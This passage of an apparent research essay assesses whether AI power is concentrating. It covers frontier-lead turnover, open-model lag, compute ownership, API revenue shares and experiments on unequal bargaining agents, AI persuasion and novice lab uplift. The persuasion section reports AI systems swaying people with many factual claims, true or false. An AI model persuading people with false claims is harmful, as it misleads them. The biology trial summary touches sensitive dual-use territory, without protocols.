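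### Turnover at the top

The lead among closed models on the Capabilities Index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader kept it for about seven weeks. In Epoch AI's scores, six models took the lead in turn between November 2025 and April 2026, four from OpenAI and two from Google. Some of these changes may be measurement error. For example, GPT-5.2 passed Gemini 3 Pro by 0.27 points, but the margin of error on each score is several points.

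Rapid turnover is evidence that no developer has kept a clear lead for long, at least among released models. That should reassure people who fear a single dominant company, although a short lead would give a bigger advantage if research sped up.

But the lead is still concentrated if only a few companies take turns holding it. Suppose three companies have the best models and each leads for a third of the time. Customers can switch between them, which limits what any one can charge. But if all three withhold a capability, by choice or because one government orders them to, customers can't get it elsewhere. Whichever company is ahead, only a few people decide what the best models may do. Short spells in the lead show that these companies are close to one another, but not how far behind everyone else is. None of the six models that led between November and April had open weights.

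### The cost of catching up

A capability becomes cheaper to reproduce after it first appears, so more developers can afford it. Cunningham and colleagues discuss estimates that the required compute falls by a factor of between 1.5 and 10 each year. The lowest estimate covers only small models and the first main stage of training. Grok-4 cost an estimated $480 million to train. If the price of compute stayed the same, matching it two years later would cost $213 million at the slowest rate, $53 million at a threefold rate and $4.8 million at the fastest.

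Individual pairs of models differ even more. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 had almost the same score, though DeepSeek used about an eighth as much compute and released its model three months later. Kimi K2.5, released half a year after Grok 4, scored slightly higher with about one eighty-sixth of the compute. Epoch calls its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative, and even if it is right, the comparison may partly reflect how inefficiently xAI trained Grok 4. For models trained by distillation, the compute figures also leave out what was used to train the stronger model.

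The difference in running costs depends just as much on which models are compared. On hacking tasks that both models could reliably complete, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $0.28, 45 times less, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out five months later. For GLM-5.2 and the closed model it matched, costs differed by a factor of only two and a half. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar ability, and found DeepSeek's model anywhere from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Closed developers also sell older capabilities cheaply, so a falling price does not show that access no longer depends on them. All these figures use advertised prices, which include profits and may reflect temporary discounts.

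A given AI capability can reach ordinary users within a year of first appearing. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the best models. This helps people with medical or legal questions more than it helps anyone who has to keep up with whoever has the best models.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Lag estimates start from the day a developer releases a model, but the developer may have used it for months by then. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by a model it had not released. Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician appears in Epoch AI's data as an unreleased system without a score. Epoch acknowledges that its estimate may be too low because leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models.

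Suppose a closed developer uses each model internally for three months before release, while an open developer publishes immediately. If the public lag is four months, the open developer is actually seven months behind. If the open developer also waits a month before publishing, the actual lag is six months. Z.ai, for example, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety tests with selected partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

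The lag of open models behind internal models is the lag that matters for the danger that a few people might use AI to gain decisive power. Outsiders also have the least data on this lag.

### Dependence on the leaders

Some of the trailing models' progress may come from the leading models. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model.

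The Decoder argues that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests and badly at hacking. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with attacks, so Fable's outputs would contain little about hacking for another model to learn from. But weak hacking could have other causes, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 does not fit the pattern. CAISI found that it matched a closed model from February 2026 at hacking but only one from December 2025 overall, so hacking was a relative strength. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) attributes Z.ai's success more simply to the company being very good at this work and having done it for longer than almost anyone else.

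If distillation matters a lot, the leaders partly control how far behind the others are. They could detect and block suspicious customers, show less of their models' reasoning, or sell their best models to fewer people. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation and US limits on chip exports among the reasons Chinese developers may fall further behind. A short lag would then be weak evidence that open developers could keep up with a company that kept its best AI to itself.

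### Will developers keep releasing weights?

A developer can catch up and then keep its model closed. Meta made its Llama models available for download, but in April 2026 it offered Muse Spark only through a service. Alibaba, which has published many open models, did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus.

Other companies publish models that are weaker than the ones they sell. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. The open model scored 140.79 on Epoch AI's index, and the closed one scored 150.00. That gap is larger than the average gap between open and closed models in 2026. The release gave OpenAI's customers and rivals a free model that didn't threaten its best product.

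Most of the leading open models now come from a few Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. The House Homeland Security Committee describes their releases as a Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent, and says that "the monetization phase has begun". The committee wants the United States to build its own alternative, so it has a reason to stress this danger. Still, if companies publish free weights to win customers, they will have less reason to do so once they have enough customers or need the revenue.

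Safety concerns could also lead developers to stop releasing open models. In August, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman warned that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI has a commercial interest in this warning because it competes with those models, but AISI, which has no such interest, also says that releasing a model with dangerous capabilities creates a permanent risk of misuse. A government that accepted this argument might allow open release only below a certain level of capability. The lag would then depend on that limit, however good the open developers were.

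If developers stopped releasing open models, people would still have the ones they had already downloaded, but those would fall further behind the best closed models. A lag of four months would grow to sixteen after a year.

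## Measurements: who owns the computing power and earns the revenue

A developer whose model matches the leading one still needs chips to run it and money to train the next one. Chip designers such as Nvidia hire a manufacturer to make their chips. Cloud companies buy the chips and put them in data centres. AI developers rent or build data centres and sell access to their models. A few companies dominate each stage, but they are mostly different companies from one stage to the next. People sometimes quote a share of one stage as if it were a share of another.

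### Chips

Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the value of AI chips sold in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs. The company later reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, including $89 billion from data centres (Semafor, *Nvidia posts blowout quarter amid sustained chip demand*, 2026). Epoch AI cites Nvidia's statements that its top four or five customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026.

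The 83% probably overstates Nvidia's share of computing power, because it measures money and Nvidia charges high prices. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. By the end of 2025, TPUs could together do as many operations a second as almost 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. That was nearly a fifth of all the AI computing power sold by then. Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design AI chips.

Most of these designers depend on the same manufacturer, the Taiwanese company TSMC. Stead and Hobbs say it makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips. A cloud company that replaced Nvidia's chips with Google's would still rely on TSMC.

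Governments can use this dependence. The United States limits exports of advanced chips to China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, a share that has fallen over time. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smugglers may have brought more than 100,000 chips into China in 2024, but closing the gap would take millions.

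Chinese developers have stayed within about four to nine months of the leading models despite having a small share of the world's compute. That share seems to be enough to follow closely, at least while followers can learn from the leaders' models. It may not be enough to take the lead, or to run as many copies of a model as an American rival can.

### Who owns and who uses the data centres

Epoch AI's estimates of ownership do not support Stead and Hobbs's claim that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. The table gives Epoch's figures for the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents.

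| Company | Compute owned | Compute used by its frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | No estimate |
| Amazon | 2.5 | No estimate |
| Meta | 2.25 | 1.0 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | None |
| OpenAI | Very little | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | Very little | 1.2 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Most of what it uses | 0.6 |

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. Amazon, Microsoft and Google owned about 11 million of them, or 55%. Adding Meta brings the share to about 66%. Epoch AI reports that these four companies and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

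The claim about three companies may have started as a statistic about cloud computing in general. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (January 2026) also gave the cloud figure as "roughly two-thirds". This spending includes ordinary storage, databases and websites, but not the chips Google uses for its own products. The three companies' share of the cloud is rising slowly. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put it at 61% in the third quarter of 2023 and 63% in the third quarter of 2025.

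Control could still be more concentrated than ownership. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says that Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and then rents them out to its own customers. The ownership figures are also uncertain because they combine company disclosures with outside analysts' estimates. They are based on each chip's maximum speed, but chips with the same maximum can perform differently on real work.

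Most AI compute does not go to frontier developers. The five developers in the table used about 6 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million were operating at the time, not counting new chips still being installed, which takes months. The five developers used less than 40% of the operating chips. Companies use other chips to choose adverts, recommend videos, add AI features to search engines, or serve the cloud companies' other customers.

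OpenAI, probably the largest user, had about a ninth of the operating compute, far less than the hypothetical owner of 90 chips out of 100 whose output nobody else could match. But some companies could expand quickly because they own more chips than their AI developers use. Google's AI developer used about a third of Google's chips, so Google could triple its developer's supply without buying more, though its advertising business and cloud customers would suffer.

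Anthropic is one of those customers and rents most of its compute from Google and Amazon. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company. A provider could weaken a developer by refusing to renew its contract, though the provider would lose a large income. The developer could look for another provider, but few companies could supply a million chips at short notice.

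Shares of compute use can also change within a year or two. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That sum would pay for a hundred training runs at the estimated cost of Grok-4, but OpenAI will not spend it all on training. In 2025, about half of its compute served customers, and the rest went to research and training.

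### Who earns the revenue

*Open-weight AI*, a World Economic Forum article by Hrant Kostanyan (2026), reports that three providers account for about 88% of US businesses' use of AI models through APIs, the connections over which one company's software sends requests to another's. Kostanyan works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models and would gain if businesses moved away from those three providers, but he reports the figure correctly and names its source, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures.

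*2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Anthropic received 40% of spending on models through APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The estimates draw on a survey of 495 people who make decisions about AI at US companies. Respondents gave the share of their AI work that ran on each model. The researchers weighted the answers by the size of each company's applications, and checked the results against published accounts where they could. The figures leave out chatbot subscriptions, so they don't cover all use of AI. Menlo, which published the report, is an investor in Anthropic.

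Another venture capital firm, a16z, got a very different ranking when it surveyed the heads of technology at 100 of the world's largest companies. OpenAI received 56% of these companies' spending on models, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. The technology heads expected the 2026 shares to be 53% for OpenAI and 18% each for Anthropic and Google, a total of 89%. OpenAI's share is about twice as high as in the other survey, but the three companies' combined share is almost the same. The other survey's combined figure of 88% is a reasonable estimate for large businesses in late 2025, though open models have gained users since.

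Menlo's figures also show that leading companies can compete hard for first place while together taking market share from everyone else. In 2023 OpenAI had 50% of the market, Anthropic 12% and Google 7%. By 2025 OpenAI had lost nearly half its share, but the three companies' combined share had risen from 69% to 88%.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which sums the squares of all companies' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The three companies alone contribute 2,693 points in 2023 and 2,770 in 2025, both well above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines. Their contribution hardly changed because the fall in OpenAI's share offset the growth of the other two, but the market became harder for other developers to enter.

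### Why costs favour a few companies

A developer has to pay for training before it has any customers, and cannot get the money back if the model fails. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* lists the ways closed developers recover this cost: fees for each token (a word or piece of a word) the model processes, subscriptions, and charges for customising a model.

Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and running it costs $20 a year per customer. In the first year, a developer with 100 million customers would spend $30 per customer, including training, while one with 10 million would spend $120. If both charged $40, the larger developer would make a $1 billion profit, enough to train another model, and the smaller one would lose $80 per customer.

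In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) lists this economic loop, in which revenue pays for more compute, as one of the sources of concentration. Menlo estimates that businesses spent $12.5 billion on models through APIs in 2025, and that developers outside the top three received 12% of it, or about $1.5 billion between them. All of that revenue would have paid for about three training runs at Grok-4's estimated cost. Developers with rich parent companies or investors can spend more than they earn, as Meta does, but only as long as someone is willing to keep paying.

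Control over other stages adds to the advantage. Corrigan's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (2025) names four chokepoints: computing resources, data, access to models and distribution of products. A company that owns a popular operating system or office program can put its own model in front of hundreds of millions of people. Corrigan expects the industry to become less competitive if governments do nothing. He also warns that a few companies building nearly identical systems would share the same weaknesses. Marciniak points out that customers may be choosing between several models that all run on one company's cloud.

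Serving each customer costs more with AI than with most software, which helps smaller developers. Another copy of a word processor costs its maker almost nothing, but every answer from a language model uses compute. If running the model in the example cost $200 a customer instead of $20, the larger developer would spend $210 on each customer and the smaller one $300, or 1.4 times as much instead of four times. The more each customer uses an AI system, the less the size of the customer base matters, provided that both developers pay the same price for compute.

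### Price competition and switching

If several developers offer equally good models, each can win customers by cutting its price until it barely covers the cost of running the model. Customers gain, but nobody recovers the cost of training, and some developers give up. Price competition can therefore spread the use of AI while reducing the number of companies that build it.

Open weights push prices down further, because any cloud company can download an open model and sell access to it without having paid to train it. The original developer then has to find money elsewhere, perhaps from a service of its own, a parent company or a government.

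Competition also requires customers who are willing to switch providers. Services such as OpenRouter make switching technically easy by letting software developers reach many companies' models through one account. But Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) reports that only 11% of the teams in a mid-2025 survey had changed provider in the previous year. Brookings attributes such loyalty to lock-in, because customers build their applications around one provider's features. When OpenAI changed how software connects to GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced costly changes.

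Because the market was growing fast, OpenAI could lose half its share even though few customers switched providers. Menlo estimates that business spending on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, grew 3.2-fold in 2025. If spending triples, two thirds of the year's total is new money that any company can win, even if every existing customer stays and spends as much as before. Customers can also add a second provider while keeping the first, as many large companies have done. Once growth slows, customers' reluctance to switch will protect the leaders much more.

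### Cheap open models

Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied why customers don't save money by choosing open models. In the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, Nagle reports that closed models accounted for roughly 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, although they cost six times as much on average. The sixfold price difference follows from these shares, since closed models earned 1.2% of the revenue for each 1% of usage (96/80) and open models earned 0.2% (4/20).

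The data came from OpenRouter between May and September 2025. MIT Sloan notes that the service accounts for only about 1% of the world's spending on running AI models, and that its customers are probably more willing than most to try open ones. If so, closed models had an even larger share in the rest of the market. Nagle and Yue found that customers often paid for a closed model when an open one was cheaper and did better on tests. Moving that work to the better open models would have cut average prices by more than 70%. Extrapolating to the whole market, they estimated savings of about $25 billion for 2025.

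Nagle and Yue suggest that switching costs, brand loyalty or a lack of information could explain the choice, but their data do not separate these causes. Some customers may also have had good reasons for it, since open models trail closed models by more on private tests than on public ones, and the real savings would then be smaller. Many businesses also distrust Chinese developers, whose open models made up only 1% of business API use in Menlo's survey.

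Usage changed greatly in 2026. Vercel, which runs a service similar to OpenRouter, publishes monthly figures. Its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) covers June, and its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* covers July. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) adds a figure for August. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the investor Tunguz (2026), gives the share on OpenRouter for a single week.

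| Period | Service | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–September 2025 | OpenRouter | About 20% | About 4% |
| April 2026 | Vercel | 11% | No figure |
| June 2026 | Vercel | 29% | Under 4% |
| July 2026 | Vercel | No figure | 8.6% |
| 22 August 2026 | Vercel | 62% | No figure |
| One week in mid-2026 | OpenRouter | 69% | No figure |

In June, closed models on Vercel's service earned about ten times as much per token as open ones, perhaps because customers gave open models simple bulk work. Only about one in eight of Vercel's business customers ran an open model in production that month, and a few very large customers could account for much of the rise in open-model use. More than 90% of July's growth in spending on open models went to two developers, Moonshot and Z.ai.

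Businesses in general have moved more slowly. Ramp, which handles other companies' spending, tracks how many of its customers pay for platforms that host open models. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that 6.1% of the customers that bought any AI paid for such platforms in July, up from 4.5% in January, though Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated.

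Open models have made many users less dependent on the leading companies, because they can keep working if a closed provider raises its prices. But revenue has spread much less than use. Most of it still goes to the leading companies, which can spend it on training frontier models that open developers cannot afford to match.

### Who makes the models people download

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads made between June 2020 and August 2025 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day. For much of the analysis they also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps downloading old models that nobody uses.

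Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of model downloads. Their share then became marginal as individuals and online communities began adapting open models, especially image generators. The share for all companies fell from about 70% to 37%, while the share for individual users rose from 17% to 39%. In the last year of the data, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads of new models and American developers for 15.8%. DeepSeek and Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, together accounted for 14%, and downloads began to grow more concentrated again.

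These shares overstate how many people can build a capable model from scratch. One group, lmstudio-community, received 16.4% of recent downloads, more than any other publisher, but it repackages models trained by others to use less memory. Such groups make access much more practical, but they depend on DeepSeek, Alibaba and similar companies to keep releasing weights.

Most downloads are also of very small models. In 2025 the median downloaded model had 406 million weights, about a thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. The mean was about 20 billion because a minority of users with powerful computers downloaded much larger models. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, since a company can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it.

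Among these models, the share of downloads going to those with published training data fell from 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. People can run a model without its training data, but they would find it harder to check it for a hidden loyalty or to train a similar one.

### Training over the internet

Groups without a large data centre could pool chips spread across many places. The main difficulty is communication between the chips. In ordinary training, thousands of chips each process some text and then combine their adjustments to the weights before taking the next step. Inside a data centre they do this over very fast cables.

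Suppose a model has 10 billion weights, the adjustment to each weight takes one byte, and a training step takes ten seconds. Sending 10 gigabytes over a connection of one gigabit a second takes 80 seconds, so the chips would be idle most of the time if the sites exchanged adjustments after every step. If each site instead takes a hundred steps alone before the sites combine their results, the chips are idle for only 80 seconds after every 1,000 seconds of work. However, the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make training less effective. A model with a trillion weights would need more than two hours for each exchange over the same connection.

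The American company Prime Intellect used a method of this kind in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1 on chips across three continents. The model has 10 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the total was about 6 × 10^22 operations. The largest training runs in 2025 used around 10^26, about 1,700 times as many.

Prime Intellect built its later models on open weights from Chinese companies, using an Alibaba model for INTELLECT-2 and a Z.ai model for INTELLECT-3. It then trained them further on practice tasks. This stage suits scattered computers better than initial training does, because each computer can attempt tasks on its own and send back only the results. Even so, the company trained INTELLECT-3 on 512 chips in a single cluster.

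The world has enough chips for a much larger effort. If H100s ran at 40% of their maximum speed, about 29,000 of them could complete 10^26 operations in 100 days. If slow connections halved their efficiency, the job would take 58,000, or 0.3% of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. Renting those 58,000 chips at an assumed $2 an hour each would cost about $280 million, and the experiments that precede a final run could cost several times more. Pooling chips does not make frontier training cheap, but it removes the need for one enormous site, which makes a project harder for a government or landlord to shut down.

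### Public compute

Governments can pay for compute that companies don't control. In Switzerland, two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre trained a language model called Apertus and released it in September 2025 with its weights, training data and code. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out at about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Training INTELLECT-1 took about a hundredth as many operations, and a 10^26 run would take about sixteen times as many. The centre's Alps supercomputer has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips that are roughly as fast as the H100. If Alps did nothing else, it could complete 10^26 operations in nine or ten months.

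The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, which began in January 2024, gives academic researchers computing time from government agencies and from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Dividing the time among many projects lets more people study AI and test companies' claims, but no project gets enough to train a frontier model. The companies could also stop donating.

The European Union's plans are much larger. In 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund to support four or five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Even if these chips were only as fast as H100s, one site running at 40% of maximum speed could complete 10^26 operations in about a month. A European developer with sole use of a site could therefore carry out a final training run on the scale of those in 2025.

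Keeping up would be harder. If each chip were as fast as three H100s, five gigafactories would provide 1.5 million H100-equivalents, slightly less than OpenAI alone used in December 2025, and researchers and businesses across the continent would have to share that capacity. OpenAI's budget for 2026 is more than twice the whole fund. The plan also relies on private investors, who will want a return and perhaps a say in who gets the compute.

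Public ownership of data centres leaves the earlier stages of the supply chain unchanged. Alps runs on Nvidia's chips, and European gigafactories would probably have to buy from Nvidia or another American designer. If the US government restricted exports of those chips, it could hold back a public European developer much as it has held back Chinese companies.

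## Experiments: what equal and unequal access do to outcomes

No experiment can test whether wide access to AI prevents a seizure of power. Researchers would have to take dozens of similar countries, spread AI widely in some, restrict it to a few people in the others, and wait to see where a small group took over. They can test only single steps, such as whether a person with a better model beats someone with a worse one, or how much a model helps a beginner in a laboratory.

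### Bargaining with unequal agents

An AI agent is a system that acts for someone, such as by negotiating and closing a sale. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a rare test of such agents with real people and real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and each received $100 to spend. Their agents then traded without consulting them. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees didn't know which run would count or how the runs differed.

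People completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each difference was 12% or 13% of the mean price, which was about $20. The same buyer bought a broken folding bicycle from the same seller for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did.

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Anthropic also asked them to rank their results from all four runs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run, a split that chance could easily produce.

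But 28 people are too few to show that the losers cannot tell that they lost. For the result to be statistically significant, at least 20 of them would have had to prefer the same model. Even if 65% of all such people preferred Opus, a sample of 28 would include 20 or more who did only about 30% of the time. Second-hand goods also have no obvious fair price, so a bad deal is harder to spot than with groceries. The participants were volunteers from a company that sells both models and charges more for Opus.

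*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) had already found a similar pattern in a simulation without human participants. Nine models bargained with one another over cars, electronics and houses with real retail prices. In the baseline deals, DeepSeek-R1, a strong negotiator, acted for both sides. When a weaker model replaced it on one side, sellers with the weaker agent received 7–14% less, and buyers with the weaker agent paid 1–2% more.

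These are changes in price, and profit can change by much more. If a seller's goods cost her 80% of what a strong agent would get for them, a 14% lower price wipes out 70% of her profit. Buyers lost only 2%, but a merchant with a 5% profit margin who got 2% more on every sale would raise his profit by 40%. Weak agents also made costly mistakes. The model that overspent most often exceeded its buyer's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1, and such failures were worst for buyers with little to spend.

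In both experiments the weaker models were much smaller or older than the stronger one, so neither experiment shows what people would lose by using an open model a few months behind the best closed one.

A stronger position does not always bring a better deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood this information but did not reliably gain from it. Opening offers largely determined the final agreements. Models that bargain more skilfully might use the information better.

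People with access to a good model can also fail to use it well. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, with help from a model that negotiated better than humans do. It could advise them, coach them or bargain in their place. The model's proposals created more total gain than the players' own, but players who only received advice often changed or ignored it. Players did better when they let the model decide. If that is generally true, people may get the full benefit of access only by handing over decisions, which Kulveit and colleagues fear will leave humans without influence.

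*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies for unequal agents. Everyone could have a basic agent, or markets could check agents' abilities and match each one only with its equals. It says an easy solution is unlikely, but adds that agents could reduce the power online platforms now have over their users.

### The same assistant for everyone

Early workplace trials suggested that giving everyone the same model would make people more equal. In one study of 5,172 customer-support workers, an AI assistant helped novices solve 30–34% more problems per hour but did little for the most experienced workers.

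A trial in Kenya found the opposite. Otis, Clarke and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave a random half of the small business owners in the trial an adviser built on GPT-4. The trial ran on WhatsApp from May to November 2023 with 640 owners, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. Four in five owners had never used a generative AI tool. The adviser had no clear effect on average revenue or profit. But it made owners whose businesses were weak at the start do nearly 10% worse, while those with strong businesses may have gained more than 15%. The two groups seemed to ask similar questions and get similar advice, but they differed in which advice they acted on.

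The newest trial, reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), again found that AI narrowed the gap in performance. Its participants were 1,174 adults in Argentina, recruited in late 2025. Each answered an email from an imaginary boss by working out what had gone wrong in a business and proposing a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant built on GPT-4.1. Without the assistant, the more educated participants scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated. If scores follow a bell curve, the average more educated participant did better than about 71% of the less educated. With the assistant, both education groups improved, and the gap fell to 0.14 standard deviations, about a quarter of its size without the assistant.

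The researchers then took the assistant away and asked everyone about the same problem. The less educated participants who had used it did slightly better than those who had not, which suggests they had learned something. But they still scored 0.20 standard deviations below the more educated participants who had used it, so part of the gain in equality depended on continued access.

Differences between the tasks may explain why the two trials had conflicting results. In Argentina the task was only to write a good email, and the assistant could write most of it. In Kenya an owner had to decide which suggestions suited her business and then carry them out. Some of the other studies that Cruces and colleagues review fit this explanation, including one of a university debating competition in which AI helped the more able debaters more. But the trials also differed in country, year and model,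 so the explanation remains a guess. Anderson et al. (2026), in *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, have registered a trial with entrepreneurs in Kampala that could show whether the Kenyan result holds elsewhere.

How much a business gains from AI may depend less on its size than on whether it knows how to use it. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports experiments in online retail that found only limited evidence that AI's effect on sales differed between small and large sellers. *Mapping AI into Production* reports a trial with 515 fast-growing start-ups. Researchers told some of them how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, and these start-ups found 44% more uses for it than the rest. A programme to spread access could therefore achieve more if it also showed firms how others use AI.

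### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a team mainly from AISI and the University of Oxford, compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about something else, AI raised agreement by about 13 points, ordinary people by 4.7 and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters, who included four world champions, did worse than AI even though they had chosen the topics, done paid research and could win £1,000.

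The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. The AI systems replied almost at once with 294 words on average, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and participants mostly couldn't tell which were false.

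AI also beat professionals at raising money. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers from a British fundraising firm increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If a campaign drew one voter in ten into such a conversation and it worked equally well on them, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 1.3 points at first and 0.2 points months later. That could decide a very close vote if the conversations took place just before it. But the participants were paid volunteers who typically talked for 14 minutes, and most voters would not give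 a campaign that much time.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. Rich companies, campaigns and governments might get the best systems or use them more. The companies that supply the systems could also decide which positions their models will argue for, which would give them influence even if every campaign had equal access. But cheap persuasion could instead help small charities and activists compete with better-funded rivals.

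Open-weight models would weaken the suppliers' influence, because a campaign with the weights could make the model argue for anything. If volume matters more than quality, an open-weight model some months behind the best could persuade almost as well. But the experiments used only closed models and never set a stronger system against a weaker one. Each participant also heard from just one side, whereas in an election both sides would probably use AI and might cancel each other out. The side that could pay for more conversations would still have an advantage.

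### Novices in the laboratory

Wide access also helps people who might misuse AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of how much that help matters in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

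The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, though chance could account for that difference. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn how to handle equipment from video than from text.

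With only nine successes in all, the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. The researchers had expected 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because so few did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The team's best estimate from all the tasks combined was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.6 times.

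The result is even weaker evidence about later models. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and wrong lists of materials, errors that better models could avoid. Many participants also used the models poorly. For example, 40% never uploaded a picture of their work for the AI to examine. People with more practice, or with software built for laboratory work, might get much further. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

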